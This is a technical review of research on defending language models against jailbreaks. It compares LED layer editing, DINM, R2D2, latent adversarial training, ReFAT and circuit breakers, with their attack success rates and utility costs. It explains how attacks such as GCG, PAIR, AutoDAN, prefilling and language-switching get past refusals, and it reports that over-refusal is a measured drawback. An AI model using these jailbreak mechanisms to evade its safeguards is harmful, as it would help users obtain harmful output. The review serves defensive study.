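Zhao and colleagues sometimes describe $v_l$ as logits, the raw scores before the softmax, and sometimes as probabilities. The formula gives very different results for the two. If no other words compete, raw scores of 10.0 for "Sorry" and 9.6 for "Sure" correspond to probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio of "Sure" to "Sorry" is 0.67 with probabilities but 0.96 with raw scores. With raw scores, many layers would therefore pass the threshold for almost any plausible word. The values in the example add up to 1, so probabilities are the natural reading.

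The pseudocode contains a more serious discrepancy. It uses a safety score, which looks at a set $R$ of refusal tokens:

$$s(h_l) = \frac{\max_{r \in R} v_l(r)}{\max_t v_l(t)}$$

and it selects layers that score below 0.5. This sounds like the same test turned around, but it can give the opposite verdict. In Zhao and colleagues' own example "Sorry" is the top token, so the safety score is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 and the layer is safe. The toxic score of 0.67 makes the same layer toxic. The paper's graph of the scores doesn't settle the matter, because its axis is labeled "Safety Score" and its caption describes a toxic score. Anyone who reimplements LED has to choose between the two, and the choice could change which layers become targets.

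On Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, the search selected layers 29, 30 and 31. Both models have 32 layers, numbered from 0, so these are the last three. Zhao and colleagues infer that several late layers contain toxic information and that the problem isn't confined to the final output.

The result supports a weaker claim than that. The toxic token comes from the final answer, which layer 31 produces, so layer 31 automatically scores 1 as long as the model picks its top token. The layers just below it differ from it by only one or two additions to the running sum, so they likely agree with it most of the time. They would probably agree just as often when the model starts a helpful answer to a harmless question with "Sure", because the formula has no term for harm.

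Early layers could hardly score high, because hidden states begin to line up with the vocabulary only at the start of the second half of the network, according to Lad and colleagues. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) found that hidden states from the middle layers decode to broadly emotional words that differ considerably from the final output. A low toxic score in those layers may therefore mean only that the output matrix can't yet decode their hidden states. LED's toxic layers are more accurately described as layers where the harmful answer has become decodable than as layers where harmful content is stored.

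### Step 3: training earlier layers to change what later layers show

LED uses the toxic layers $T$ as targets. It edits the layers $E$, which are the safety layers and a few middle layers that contributed little to refusal in the removal test. Zhao and colleagues added the middle layers to involve more of the network in the defense.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Edited: safety layers | 2–6 | 4–6 |
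| Edited: added middle layers | 13–15 | 13–15 |
| Targets: toxic layers, weights unchanged | 29–31 | 29–31 |

LED changes eight of Mistral-7B's 32 layers and six of Llama-2-7B's, while DINM changes a single matrix. LED edits more layers in Mistral-7B because that model's original safety training was weaker.

The training data consists of pairs, each a plain harmful request $X_{\text{harm}}$ and a refusal $Y_{\text{safe}}$. For every toxic layer $t$, the loss is

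$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} = -\log P_f\big(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X_{\text{harm}}, h_t\big)$$

This is the usual loss for training a model to give a particular answer, except that LED reads the answer from the hidden state $h_t$ at each target layer. Ordinary fine-tuning would apply it only to the model's final output. One round of training on Llama-2-7B goes like this:

1. The model reads a harmful request, and LED decodes the hidden state at layer 29.
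2. The loss is high if the decoded text is unlikely to be the refusal.
3. LED works out how the weights of layers 4 to 6 and 13 to 15 would have to change to make the refusal more likely at layer 29, and adds that change to them. In symbols, $W^l \leftarrow W^l + \Delta_t^l$ for each edited layer $l$.
4. It does the same for layers 30 and 31.

Editing layers 4 to 6 can change the hidden state at layer 29 because what they add to the running sum passes up through the frozen layers above them. The edited layers have to lie below the targets because a change to layer 30, for example, couldn't affect the hidden state at layer 29.

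LED uses jailbreak prompts only to help choose the targets, not in this loss. The 200 requests that supply the training pairs are plain harmful questions from the Trojan Detection Competition 2023, so LED relies on the training to carry over from plain requests to disguised ones. If this works, it is a strength, since a defender wouldn't need to anticipate the attacks.

Llama-2-7B already refused every plain AdvBench request in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so it's less obvious what such training can improve. The hidden states at layers 29 and 30 may have decoded to a refusal less reliably than the final output did, and LED's extra targets would then give the training errors to correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar when they attribute LED's advantage over LoRA to its use of several target layers.

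Unlike DINM's loss, LED's has no term that protects answers to harmless requests, so LED relies on the choice of layers to protect them. Zhao and colleagues settled on a mixture of early and middle layers because editing only early ones made Mistral-7B too sensitive to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. They chose layers 13 to 15 by trying different sets rather than using a rule that would find the right layers in a new model. The pseudocode simply samples some extra layers from the whole network.

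In November 2024, Zhao and colleagues published the paper in the *Findings of EMNLP*, a volume from a major conference on language processing. The edited layers, targets and attack results are the same as in May. In the abstract, "toxic layers" replaces "target layers", which makes the scores sound like better evidence of harmful content than they are. The published version also reports that LED took 6.2 hours on an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, while LoRA on all layers took 1.5 hours with a small dataset. The removal search could account for much of LED's extra time, because a 32-layer model has 408 possible runs for each request, or 81,600 for 200 requests if the search tries them all.

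### Why LED leaves the toxic layers alone

Zhao and colleagues chose not to edit layers 29 to 31 for practical reasons. Earlier evidence indicated that knowledge can still be retrieved after editing, and they point out that a defender can't list every jailbreak prompt that would elicit harmful knowledge. They preferred to leave that knowledge in place and make the model refuse to use it.

LED's aim is more modest than DINM's aim of making the weights themselves less toxic, and more realistic given how little DINM seems to have erased. Zhao and colleagues state that editing safety layers doesn't erase harmful knowledge and that nobody yet knows exactly where a model stores it. LED only bypasses that knowledge, so if an attacker finds an input that the edited layers don't respond to, the rest of the network can still produce the harmful answer.

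Because the hidden state is a running sum, a high toxic score at layer 29 doesn't mean that layer 29 added the harmful content, which may have entered much earlier. Editing layer 29 could then mean trying to counteract the effects of earlier layers.

### Where attacked and plain requests diverge

Zhao and colleagues also tried to find out which layers a jailbreak affects. They made two near-copies of each of 50 jailbreak prompts generated with GCG and AutoDAN. For the first, they changed one token in the added string, then several, until the model refused. For the second, they replaced a harmful word with a harmless one, such as "bomb" with "book", and left the rest unchanged. This gave them three nearly identical prompts for each original: one that jailbreaks the model, one that it refuses and one that it can safely answer.

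They then compared the hidden states at each layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In layers 0 to 10, the hidden states for all three kinds of prompt were similar. From layer 11 on, those for the harmless prompts diverged from the other two. Those for the jailbreak prompts and the refused prompts stayed relatively similar through the middle layers and diverged only in the late layers.

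Zhao and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work mainly by interfering with the later layers. On this account, the model still represents the request as harmful in its middle layers, but the attack prevents this representation from leading to a refusal. LED would then be a good defense, because training could strengthen a signal that the attack hasn't removed.

The near-identical wording makes this a cleaner comparison than DINM's, which uses whole answers. But the late divergence would appear wherever the attack took effect, because near the top of the network one hidden state is about to produce "Sure" and the other "Sorry". The cause could be a small difference in a much earlier layer that grew along the way. A better test would be to copy hidden states from the refused run into the jailbroken one, layer by layer, as in causal tracing.

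The early similarity also seems to conflict with the removal test. If harmful and harmless prompts look alike up to layer 10, it's hard to see how layers 2 to 6 could distinguish them. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared randomly drawn harmful and harmless requests in a similar way and concluded that the lower layers can't identify malicious content. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) uses "safety layers" for the group of middle layers most important for recognizing malicious requests, while LED uses the term for early layers.

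Part of the early similarity may come from how it was measured. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* explains that a chat model's input usually ends with the same formatting tokens whatever the user asked, so the last position starts with the same vector for every prompt. If Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at that position, the states in the early layers would be similar largely because of those shared tokens.

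Cosine similarity can also miss a small but consistent difference. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, simple classifiers trained on hidden states could already distinguish ethical from unethical requests in early layers. The early layers may therefore carry a weak signal of harm that later layers amplify into a refusal. Removing layers 3 to 5 could destroy that signal, and training them could strengthen it, even if later layers determine whether the model refuses.

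## What LED achieved against jailbreaks and against ordinary fine-tuning

Training the early layers worked well in the tests that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, whatever those layers contribute to refusal. On Mistral-7B, five jailbreak attacks succeeded 85% to 100% of the time without a defense and 8.1% to 13.4% of the time after LED. On Llama-2-7B, every attack's success rate fell below 1%. Zhao and colleagues chose these two models, both from 2023, because Llama-2-7B had strong safety training and Mistral-7B had weak training.

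LED also did far better than LoRA trained on the same data, but that comparison is less convincing than it looks.

### Results against five attacks

Zhao and colleagues trained LED on 200 plain harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested it on harmful requests from AdvBench, which they turned into jailbreak prompts with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and DeepInception. They ran the attacks through EasyJailbreak, a toolkit that implements all five, and used GPT-4 for attacks that need a second model to write prompts. They report that "the two datasets", probably the editing requests and AdvBench, share no similar harmful prompts.

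The table compares LED with three other defenses. In Self-Examination, the model classifies its own answer as harmful or not, and the user sees a refusal in place of a harmful answer. SafeDecoding fine-tunes the model and then raises the probability of words from safety disclaimers during generation. LoRA is ordinary fine-tuning on LED's data. The averages are unweighted means over the five attacks.

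| ASR (%) | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | DeepInception | Average, Mistral-7B | Average, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 64.8 | 100 | 85.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.0 | 20.8 |
| Self-Examination | 1.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 29.2 | 60.3 | 23.8 | 4.3 |
| SafeDecoding | 0 | 14.6 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 1.2 |
| LoRA | 32.1 | 34.2 | 34.6 | 58.8 | 39.6 | 71.0 | 47.6 | 9.1 |
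| LED | 0 | 10.9 | 8.1 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 0.4 |

(All columns except the last are for Mistral-7B.)

Zhao and colleagues write that LED consistently outperforms the other defenses. It does have the lowest average on both models, but it doesn't win against every attack. Self-Examination did better against AutoDAN on Mistral-7B. A perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that GPT-2 finds very improbable, stopped every GCG prompt on both models, because GCG's strings look like gibberish. (It did nothing at all against the other four attacks.)

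On Mistral-7B, Self-Examination does about as well as LED against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, with each defense letting through about 10% of the prompts. LED's better average comes entirely from GPTFuzzer and especially DeepInception. But Self-Examination requires an extra query for every answer, and Zhao and colleagues didn't report how often it flags harmless answers.

The Mistral-7B results also combine two achievements. LED taught the model to refuse plain harmful requests and to keep refusing most of them when they were wrapped in jailbreak prompts. The undefended model, run without a system prompt, answered 64.8% of the harmful requests when asked plainly, so most of them needed no jailbreak. Self-Reminder, a defense that adds a paragraph of safety instructions, cut that to 3.3%, but jailbreaks still succeeded against it at rates from 53.8% for PAIR to 100% for DeepInception. Resisting jailbreaks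 is much harder than refusing plain requests, and it's the better reason to take LED seriously.

LED had less room to improve Llama-2-7B, which already refused every plain harmful request and which PAIR jailbroke only 2.1% of the time. The clearest gains were against GCG, whose success rate fell from 43.3% to 0%, and AutoDAN, whose rate fell from 26.5% to 0%. SafeDecoding matched both results. The gap between the two defenses on this model comes from GPTFuzzer, which succeeded 0.9% of the time against LED and 5.6% against SafeDecoding.

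Small differences in these tables don't deserve much weight. Zhao and colleagues name GPT-4 as the judge for their layer-removal test but don't name one for the attack results. They also don't say how many prompts they used per attack or whether they reran the attacks against the edited model. A change of judge can't easily explain a fall from 97% to 11%, but the difference between 8.7% and 11.2% could be noise.

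They didn't test DINM either, although they discuss it and borrow its idea of toxic regions. DINM's scores come from different attacks and a different judge, so we can't tell from the two sets of results which of these early editing methods protects better.

### The comparison with LoRA

LoRA used the same requests and refusals as LED, but it trained the attention and MLP parts of every layer and applied the loss only to the model's final output. LED's training included that same objective, because one of its three target layers, layer 31, is the last layer of both models, but it also had objectives at layers 29 and 30.

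After LoRA fine-tuning, the five attacks succeeded 34.2% to 71.0% of the time on Mistral-7B and 0% to 18.5% of the time on Llama-2-7B. LED did at least as well as LoRA against every attack on both models, and usually much better.

The LoRA baseline for Mistral-7B was probably too weak, perhaps because the training run was too short or used too low a learning rate. After training on 200 refusals, the model still answered 32.1% of plain harmful requests. Those requests came from a different dataset, but LED learned from the same 200 examples and reduced the figure to zero. Zhao and colleagues don't give the learning rate or the rank of the added matrices, so it's hard to check whether the run was too weak.

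GCG and PAIR succeeded against the LoRA model 34.2% and 34.6% of the time, barely more often than plain requests did. If mostly the same requests got through each time, the attacks added almost nothing, and the model had not learned to refuse those requests in any form. A better LoRA run might have closed much of the gap on these two attacks. But AutoDAN and DeepInception succeeded far more often than plain requests, so the refusals LoRA taught often failed to carry over to them.

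Zhao and colleagues also tried two other versions of LoRA on Mistral-7B. The first trained only the safety layers, which tests whether the choice of layers explains LED's success. It significantly improved robustness only against GPTFuzzer. The second trained the same layers on a larger dataset. It did considerably better, though not as well as LED, and took 3.4 GPU hours compared with LED's 6.2.

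The first result suggests that training the right layers isn't enough, because LoRA didn't benefit from being restricted to them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the key is computing the loss at several layers. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't establish it, because LED also trains layers 13 to 15, which aren't safety layers, and LoRA restricts each update to a low-rank matrix. A direct test would run LED with the same edited layers and only layer 31 as its target. If the ASR stayed near 11%, the extra targets would be unnecessary.

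The second result suggests that the amount of data matters a lot. LED may still need less of it, which would help a defender with few examples. But LoRA on all layers might have matched LED if trained on the larger dataset, and Zhao and colleagues report no such run.

The LoRA baseline is ordinary safety fine-tuning, which trains only on plain requests. Adversarial fine-tuning also trains on jailbreak prompts, so LED's lead over LoRA doesn't show whether LED would beat adversarial fine-tuning.

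### The cost in utility

Zhao and colleagues measured utility with MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, and Just-Eval, which rates five qualities of an answer, each out of 5. They compared LED with SafeDecoding and with a defense that has GPT-4 paraphrase every prompt before it reaches the model.

| | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | Just-Eval average, Mistral-7B | MT-Bench, Llama-2-7B | Just-Eval average, Llama-2-7B |
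|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 7.26 | 3.44 | 6.55 | 3.17 |
| Paraphrase | 6.71 | 3.12 | 5.81 | 2.93 |
| SafeDecoding | 6.89 | 3.22 | 5.99 | 2.95 |
| LED | 7.08 | 3.28 | 6.48 | 3.17 |

They call LED's utility loss on MT-Bench negligible, at 2% for Mistral-7B and 1% for Llama-2-7B. On Just-Eval, Llama-2-7B's average didn't change, but Mistral-7B's fell by almost 5%. The largest drop was in depth, from 2.65 to 2.36, while factual accuracy rose slightly from 4.03 to 4.11. Shorter and more cautious answers might produce this pattern. LED still kept more utility than the other two defenses on both models.

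The utility table leaves out LoRA, so it can't show whether LED, which gave stronger protection, also reduced utility more than LoRA did. Later evidence suggests that it might have. *EVA* (2026), which proposes a rival editing method, tested LED and LoRA on both older and newer models. LED lowered the MT-Bench score of Mistral-7B from 7.93 to 7.09 and that of Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, from 8.82 to 7.87. LoRA lowered them only to 7.54 and 8.39. The developers of a rival method have little reason to tune LED carefully, but LED's losses in these tests are several times larger than the 0.18 and 0.07 points that Zhao and colleagues reported.

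Neither MT-Bench nor Just-Eval measures over-refusal, which is a risk for LED because it trains only on refusals. Zhao and colleagues added middle layers to the edit partly to reduce that risk. But they didn't test any version of LED on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, so their results don't show whether the final choice of layers fixed the problem.

### Does LED need adversarial prompts?

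LED first used 500 adversarial prompts to find the toxic layers, and the paper's pseudocode lists adversarial prompts among the inputs. Zhao and colleagues claim in their conclusion that, compared with fine-tuning methods, LED "does not require any adversarial samples", but this is true only of the editing step.

The comparison with fine-tuning is also odd. The LoRA baseline never used adversarial prompts, so LED used more information about attacks in this experiment.

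How much this matters depends on what the 500 prompts contributed. The editing step used only a list of three layers derived from them, so there is little danger that LED memorized particular attacks. In both models, these were the last three layers. A defender could perhaps skip the search and always use the last three, and LED would then work without adversarial prompts. That would need testing on models where the search hasn't already been run.

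Producing the prompts takes time, though. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GCG takes 20 minutes per prompt, so producing all 500 that way would take about 167 hours. The 6.2 GPU hours reported for LED can't include that, so either Zhao and colleagues used much faster attacks for most of the prompts or they left prompt generation out of the total.

### The edited model as a judge

Zhao and colleagues also reran Self-Examination with the edited Mistral-7B, instead of the original, judging whether each answer was harmful. ASR fell markedly for all the attacks. The defense remained weakest against DeepInception, where using the edited model as a judge worked less well than using it to answer. They attribute this to the long, imaginative scenes with several characters that DeepInception produces, in which the model struggles to pick out the harmful part.

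LED trained the model only to refuse harmful requests, not to judge whether answers are harmful. If the edited model also recognizes harmful answers better, the edit has probably done more than make replies start with an apology. It may have strengthened a general signal of harm that the model uses both to refuse requests and to judge answers, which would fit the idea that the early layers help to detect harmful content.

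Another possible explanation is that the edited model may have become more likely to call any text harmful, which would also lower the ASR. Zhao and colleagues ran the judge only on answers to harmful requests. Running it on ordinary answers, and on harmless answers about dangerous-sounding subjects, would help distinguish the two explanations.

If the better explanation holds, a defender could keep the original model for writing answers and use the edited copy only to check them. Harmless answers would keep their original quality unless the checker wrongly blocked them. This setup would require a second model in memory and an extra query for each answer.

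## 2024 to 2026: adversarial fine-tuning as the main alternative

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a model on new attacks generated as the model changes. It is a more serious rival to layer editing than LED's LoRA baseline. Mazeika and colleagues introduced one such method, R2D2, in February 2024, a month before DINM. Later that year, two other groups developed versions that needed much less computation because they attacked hidden states instead of searching for text, and a third group dropped the attacks. All four groups tested their defenses on models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their scores don't measure how well the methods work on the far larger models of 2026.

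### An attack inside the training loop

Adversarial fine-tuning nests one optimization inside another. Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, give the objective for attacks on hidden states. For a harmful request $x$ with hidden states $H_x$, a refusal $y_r$ and a compliant answer $y_c$, it amounts to

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_r,\,y_c)}\left[\ \max_{\delta \in T(x)}\ \log\frac{P_\theta(y_c \mid H_x+\delta)}{P_\theta(y_r \mid H_x+\delta)}\ \right]$$

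where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\delta$ for a perturbation and $T(x)$ for the perturbations the attacker may use. The inner search looks for the $\delta$ that most favors compliance over refusal. The outer update then changes the weights so that the model refuses even with $\delta$ in place. Training alternates between the two. (Yu and colleagues' printed formula divides one log-probability by the other, which would give a lower safety score as refusal became more likely. They presumably mean the log of the ratio.)

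Without the limit $T(x)$, an attacker could overwrite the request completely, and the model would learn to refuse noise. $\delta$ is a string of added tokens in attacks on text and a vector of limited length in attacks on hidden states.

### R2D2: searching for text

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) uses GCG to find the attack prompts it trains on. Earlier researchers had trained on a fixed set of attack prompts with poor results, so Mazeika and colleagues wanted attacks that were updated as the model changed. But GCG is slow, and generating eight new prompts for each of 500 training steps would take more than 1,300 GPU hours.

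R2D2 instead reuses attacks from a pool of 180 prompts. At each step, it draws eight prompts, improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model. Over 500 steps, it draws from each slot in the pool about 22 times, so the attacks have time to become strong. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

The model's loss has three terms:

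$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(1-P_\theta(t \mid x)\big)\; -\; \log P_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)\; +\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $x$ is the attack prompt and $t$ is the text the attack is meant to elicit. The first term makes that text less likely, the second makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the third is ordinary training on harmless conversations.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral-7B, a 2023 model. It took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU hours, about 20 times as long as LED. In an adaptive attack, with prompts optimized against the resulting model itself, GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

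The protection was weaker against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several attacks, which would require even more compute.

### Latent adversarial training: searching in the hidden states

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the attack to the hidden states instead of the text. GCG has to try replacing whole tokens, but a hidden state can change by small amounts in any direction, so gradient descent can find a damaging perturbation quickly. Hidden states also represent text more abstractly, so one perturbation might stand in for many differently worded attacks.

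In their jailbreak experiments, one round of latent adversarial training (LAT) goes like this:

1. The model reads a harmful request. The search adds a vector to the hidden states of the request's tokens at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and adjusts these vectors to make a harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely.
2. With the vectors still in place, training changes the model's weights to favor the refusal over the harmful answer.
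3. A separate term, computed without any attack, protects answers to harmless requests. For Llama-3-8B it is a KL penalty like DINM's.

Sheshadri and colleagues spread the four layers evenly through the network. They settled on this after trying other choices, and they didn't look for safety layers or toxic layers. They generated the harmful requests in their training data with Mistral-7B, the harmful answers with Zephyr-7B and the refusals with Llama-2-7B-Chat, all models from 2023.

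The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (%) | PAIR | GCG | Prefilling | MMLU accuracy | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 8.9 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 100 |
| Refusal training | 14.3 | 3.9 | 13.5 | 63.9 | 100 |
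| With adversarial training | 3.3 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 61.3 | 99.8 |

Refusal training reduced the ASR for plain requests to zero but made PAIR more successful, so learning to refuse a request doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse a rewritten version. Adversarial training protected better against all three attacks but lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points. The method in the last row combines LAT with perturbations of the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so the improvement isn't due to hidden-state attacks alone.

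The adversarial version needed nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training, but still far less compute than R2D2. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Sheshadri and colleagues matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with about one thirty-sixth of the GPU hours.

### ReFAT: replacing the search with one direction

Yu and colleagues went further and removed the inner search, on the theory that very different jailbreaks all do much the same thing inside the model. They built on earlier evidence that models represent refusal along a single direction, the refusal feature. At layer $l$, it is the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests:

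$$r^{l} = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{harmful}} h^{l}(x)\; -\; \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{harmless}} h^{l}(x)$$

They measured how GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks shift the hidden state of a harmful request. In all three models they tested, the shift pointed roughly opposite to $r$, as if the attack made the request look harmless. When they took successful attacks and reset the hidden states' component along $r$ to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

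The reset is better evidence than Zhao and colleagues' comparison of hidden states because it tests whether changing the suspected cause changes the outcome. It isn't conclusive, because a strong enough push toward "harmful" could make a model refuse regardless of what the attack had done. However, Yu and colleagues found that the models' scores on MMLU and MT-Bench hardly changed, which makes a general tendency to refuse less likely.

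ReFAT (Refusal Feature Adversarial Training) therefore attacks the model by removing the refusal feature $r$. On half of the harmful examples, it removes $r$ from the hidden states, in layers 8 to 32 for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes $r$ every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction shifts as the weights change.

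This only approximates the inner maximum. To justify it, Yu and colleagues compared the refusal feature with 99 random directions and found that the features from the last few layers were among the most damaging. But 99 random directions are a weak test in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a proper search could find a more damaging direction.

The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound risky. Yu and colleagues used the same data for R2D2 and continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs token embeddings. For LAT, they tested the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. The ASRs in the table are averages over three judges. "Answered" is the share of 100 other XSTest prompts that the model answered.

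| | Mistral-7B: GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Answered | Llama-3-8B: GCG | PAIR | Answered | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 92.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 97.2 | none |
| Refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 88.4 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 96.4 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 80.0 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 90.2 | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 83.6 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 96.6 | 11 / 11 |
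| LAT | – | – | – | – | 9.1 | 20.7 | 98.0 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 88.4 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 97.6 | 1.5 / 1 |

On Mistral-7B, all the adversarial methods did much better than refusal training against GCG and AutoDAN. Against PAIR, only ReFAT did much better, while R2D2 was slightly better than refusal training and CAT slightly worse. ReFAT had the lowest ASR against GCG and PAIR on this model and used a small fraction of the computation the other methods needed. On Llama-3-8B, however, LAT and CAT both resisted GCG better than ReFAT did. R2D2 caused the most over-refusal on both models. The comparison somewhat favors ReFAT, because Yu and colleagues tuned its settings on small test sets but used the published defaults for R2D2 and CAT.

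The refusal-training row may also help explain LED's lead over LoRA. Yu and colleagues also used LoRA for their refusal training. Training on 5,000 refusals lowered Mistral-7B's ASR for plain requests from 41.1% to 13.5%, but GCG still succeeded more than half the time. Zhao and colleagues' LoRA baseline may therefore have done badly because refusals learned on plain requests often don't carry over to attacks, rather than because it was poorly tuned. If so, LED deserves more credit for getting such refusals to carry over.

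ReFAT computes its refusal feature from plain English instructions, so some GCG prompts still got through by making Llama-3-8B answer in Italian or slang.

### Circuit breakers: training without an attack

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that adversarial training teaches a model to resist particular attacks but leaves its harmful internal states intact, so a new attack can still reach them. Their method changes those states directly. It isn't strictly adversarial fine-tuning, because it doesn't search for attacks during training.

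The training data has two parts. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains material that the model should handle as before, mainly ordinary conversations and XSTest prompts. Writing $h$ for a hidden state in the original model and $\tilde h$ for the same state in the model being trained, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h, \tilde h)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h - \tilde h \rVert_2$$

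The first loss rotates the hidden states for harmful text until they are at right angles to the originals. Rotating them further doesn't reduce the loss, because negative cosines count as zero. The second loss keeps the hidden states for harmless text close to their original values. Training starts with nearly all the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts until the two count equally.

Zou and colleagues apply the first loss at layers 10 and 20 and train LoRA matrices in layers 0 to 20. As with LED, training layers above the last target would serve no purpose. The procedure takes 150 steps and 20 minutes on one A100.

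The table shows ASRs for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (2023) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024). The averages cover nine attacks and plain requests.

| ASR (%) | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no added defense | 88.7 | 69.5 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Mistral-7B, R2D2 | 7.8 | 59.9 | 46.9 | 31.7 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 11.2 | 23.3 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, no added defense | 44.5 | 18.7 | 84.9 | 38.1 |
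| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

R2D2 was slightly better against GCG, the attack used in its training, and much worse against PAIR and prefilling. This supports Zou and colleagues' criticism of training against a single attack, but it is weaker evidence about LAT or ReFAT, which they didn't test. Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) challenged Zou and colleagues' claim of robustness to attacks on the token embeddings, reaching a 100% success rate with a modified version of such an attack.

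Circuit breakers barely changed Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score, which went from 7.60 to 7.53. The R2D2 model scored only 6.00, but it came from the base version of Mistral-7B and had gone through different instruction training. When Yu and colleagues applied R2D2 to the instruction-trained version, its score fell only from 7.02 to 6.97. R2D2's main drawback seems to be over-refusal. On 500 harmless requests from real conversations, Zou and colleagues found refusal rates of 2.0% for the original Mistral-7B, 3.4% with circuit breakers and 10.6% for R2D2. Circuit breakers raised Llama-3-8B's rate from 2.2% to 6.2%.

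Zou and colleagues also tested a defense that doesn't change the weights. They trained a small classifier on Mistral-7B's hidden states at layer 16 and stopped the answer whenever the classifier detected harmful content. Averaged over plain requests and four attacks, the attack success rate was 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. The two methods refused harmless requests at about the same rate. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, which made the test easier for the defense, but the result still suggests that anyone proposing to edit weights should first check how well a detector works.

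### How different is this from layer editing?

| Method | What training optimizes | Weights that change | Data | Compute | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | One safe answer to a fixed attack prompt | One MLP matrix (about 45 million weights in Llama-2-7B) | One prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer | A few gradient steps | SafeEdit's 48 fixed attack prompts |
| LED | Refusals decoded at layers 29–31 | Six or eight layers | 200 plain requests with refusals; 500 jailbreak prompts to find targets | 6.2 GPU hours | GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, DeepInception |
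| R2D2 | Refusal under a text attack | The whole model | A pool of 180 evolving attack prompts; conversations | 128 GPU hours | HarmBench's text attacks, including GCG, PAIR and TAP |
| LAT | Refusal under perturbed hidden states | The whole model | Harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer; conversations | Under 12 hours on one GPU | GCG, PAIR, AutoPrompt, prefilling, many-shot |
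| ReFAT | Refusal with the refusal feature removed | Low-rank updates in every layer | About 10,000 requests, half of them harmful | 1.5 times the forward passes of refusal training | GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, human-written, feature removal |
| Circuit breakers | Harmful hidden states turned away from the originals | Low-rank updates in layers 0–20 | Harmful answers; conversations | 20 minutes on one GPU | GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, TAP, human-written, translation, prefilling, embeddings, hidden states |

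Layer editing doesn't always train fewer parameters than adversarial fine-tuning. If LED trains every weight in its eight layers of Mistral-7B, it adjusts about 1.7 billion parameters, nearly a quarter of the model. ReFAT's LoRA matrices for the same model contain about 340 million, although they affect every layer. Editing can also be slower. LED took almost 20 times as long as circuit breakers, though DINM, another editing method, is clearly the lightest method in the table.

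The two approaches also overlap, because DINM and LED learn by gradient descent. *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) classifies both as indirect editing, meaning fine-tuning of particular layers, and contrasts them with methods that calculate new weights with a formula. DINM and LED keep the outer update of the min-max objective but drop the inner search. DINM trains on one fixed attack prompt, while LED trains on plain requests with no perturbation.

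Circuit breakers are especially close to LED. Both set a goal for the hidden states at chosen layers and train the layers that feed into them. LED's goal is for a refusal to be readable from those states, while circuit breakers aim to move them away from their original values. Zou and colleagues also used a fixed set of layers rather than searching for the ones that matter, as LED does.

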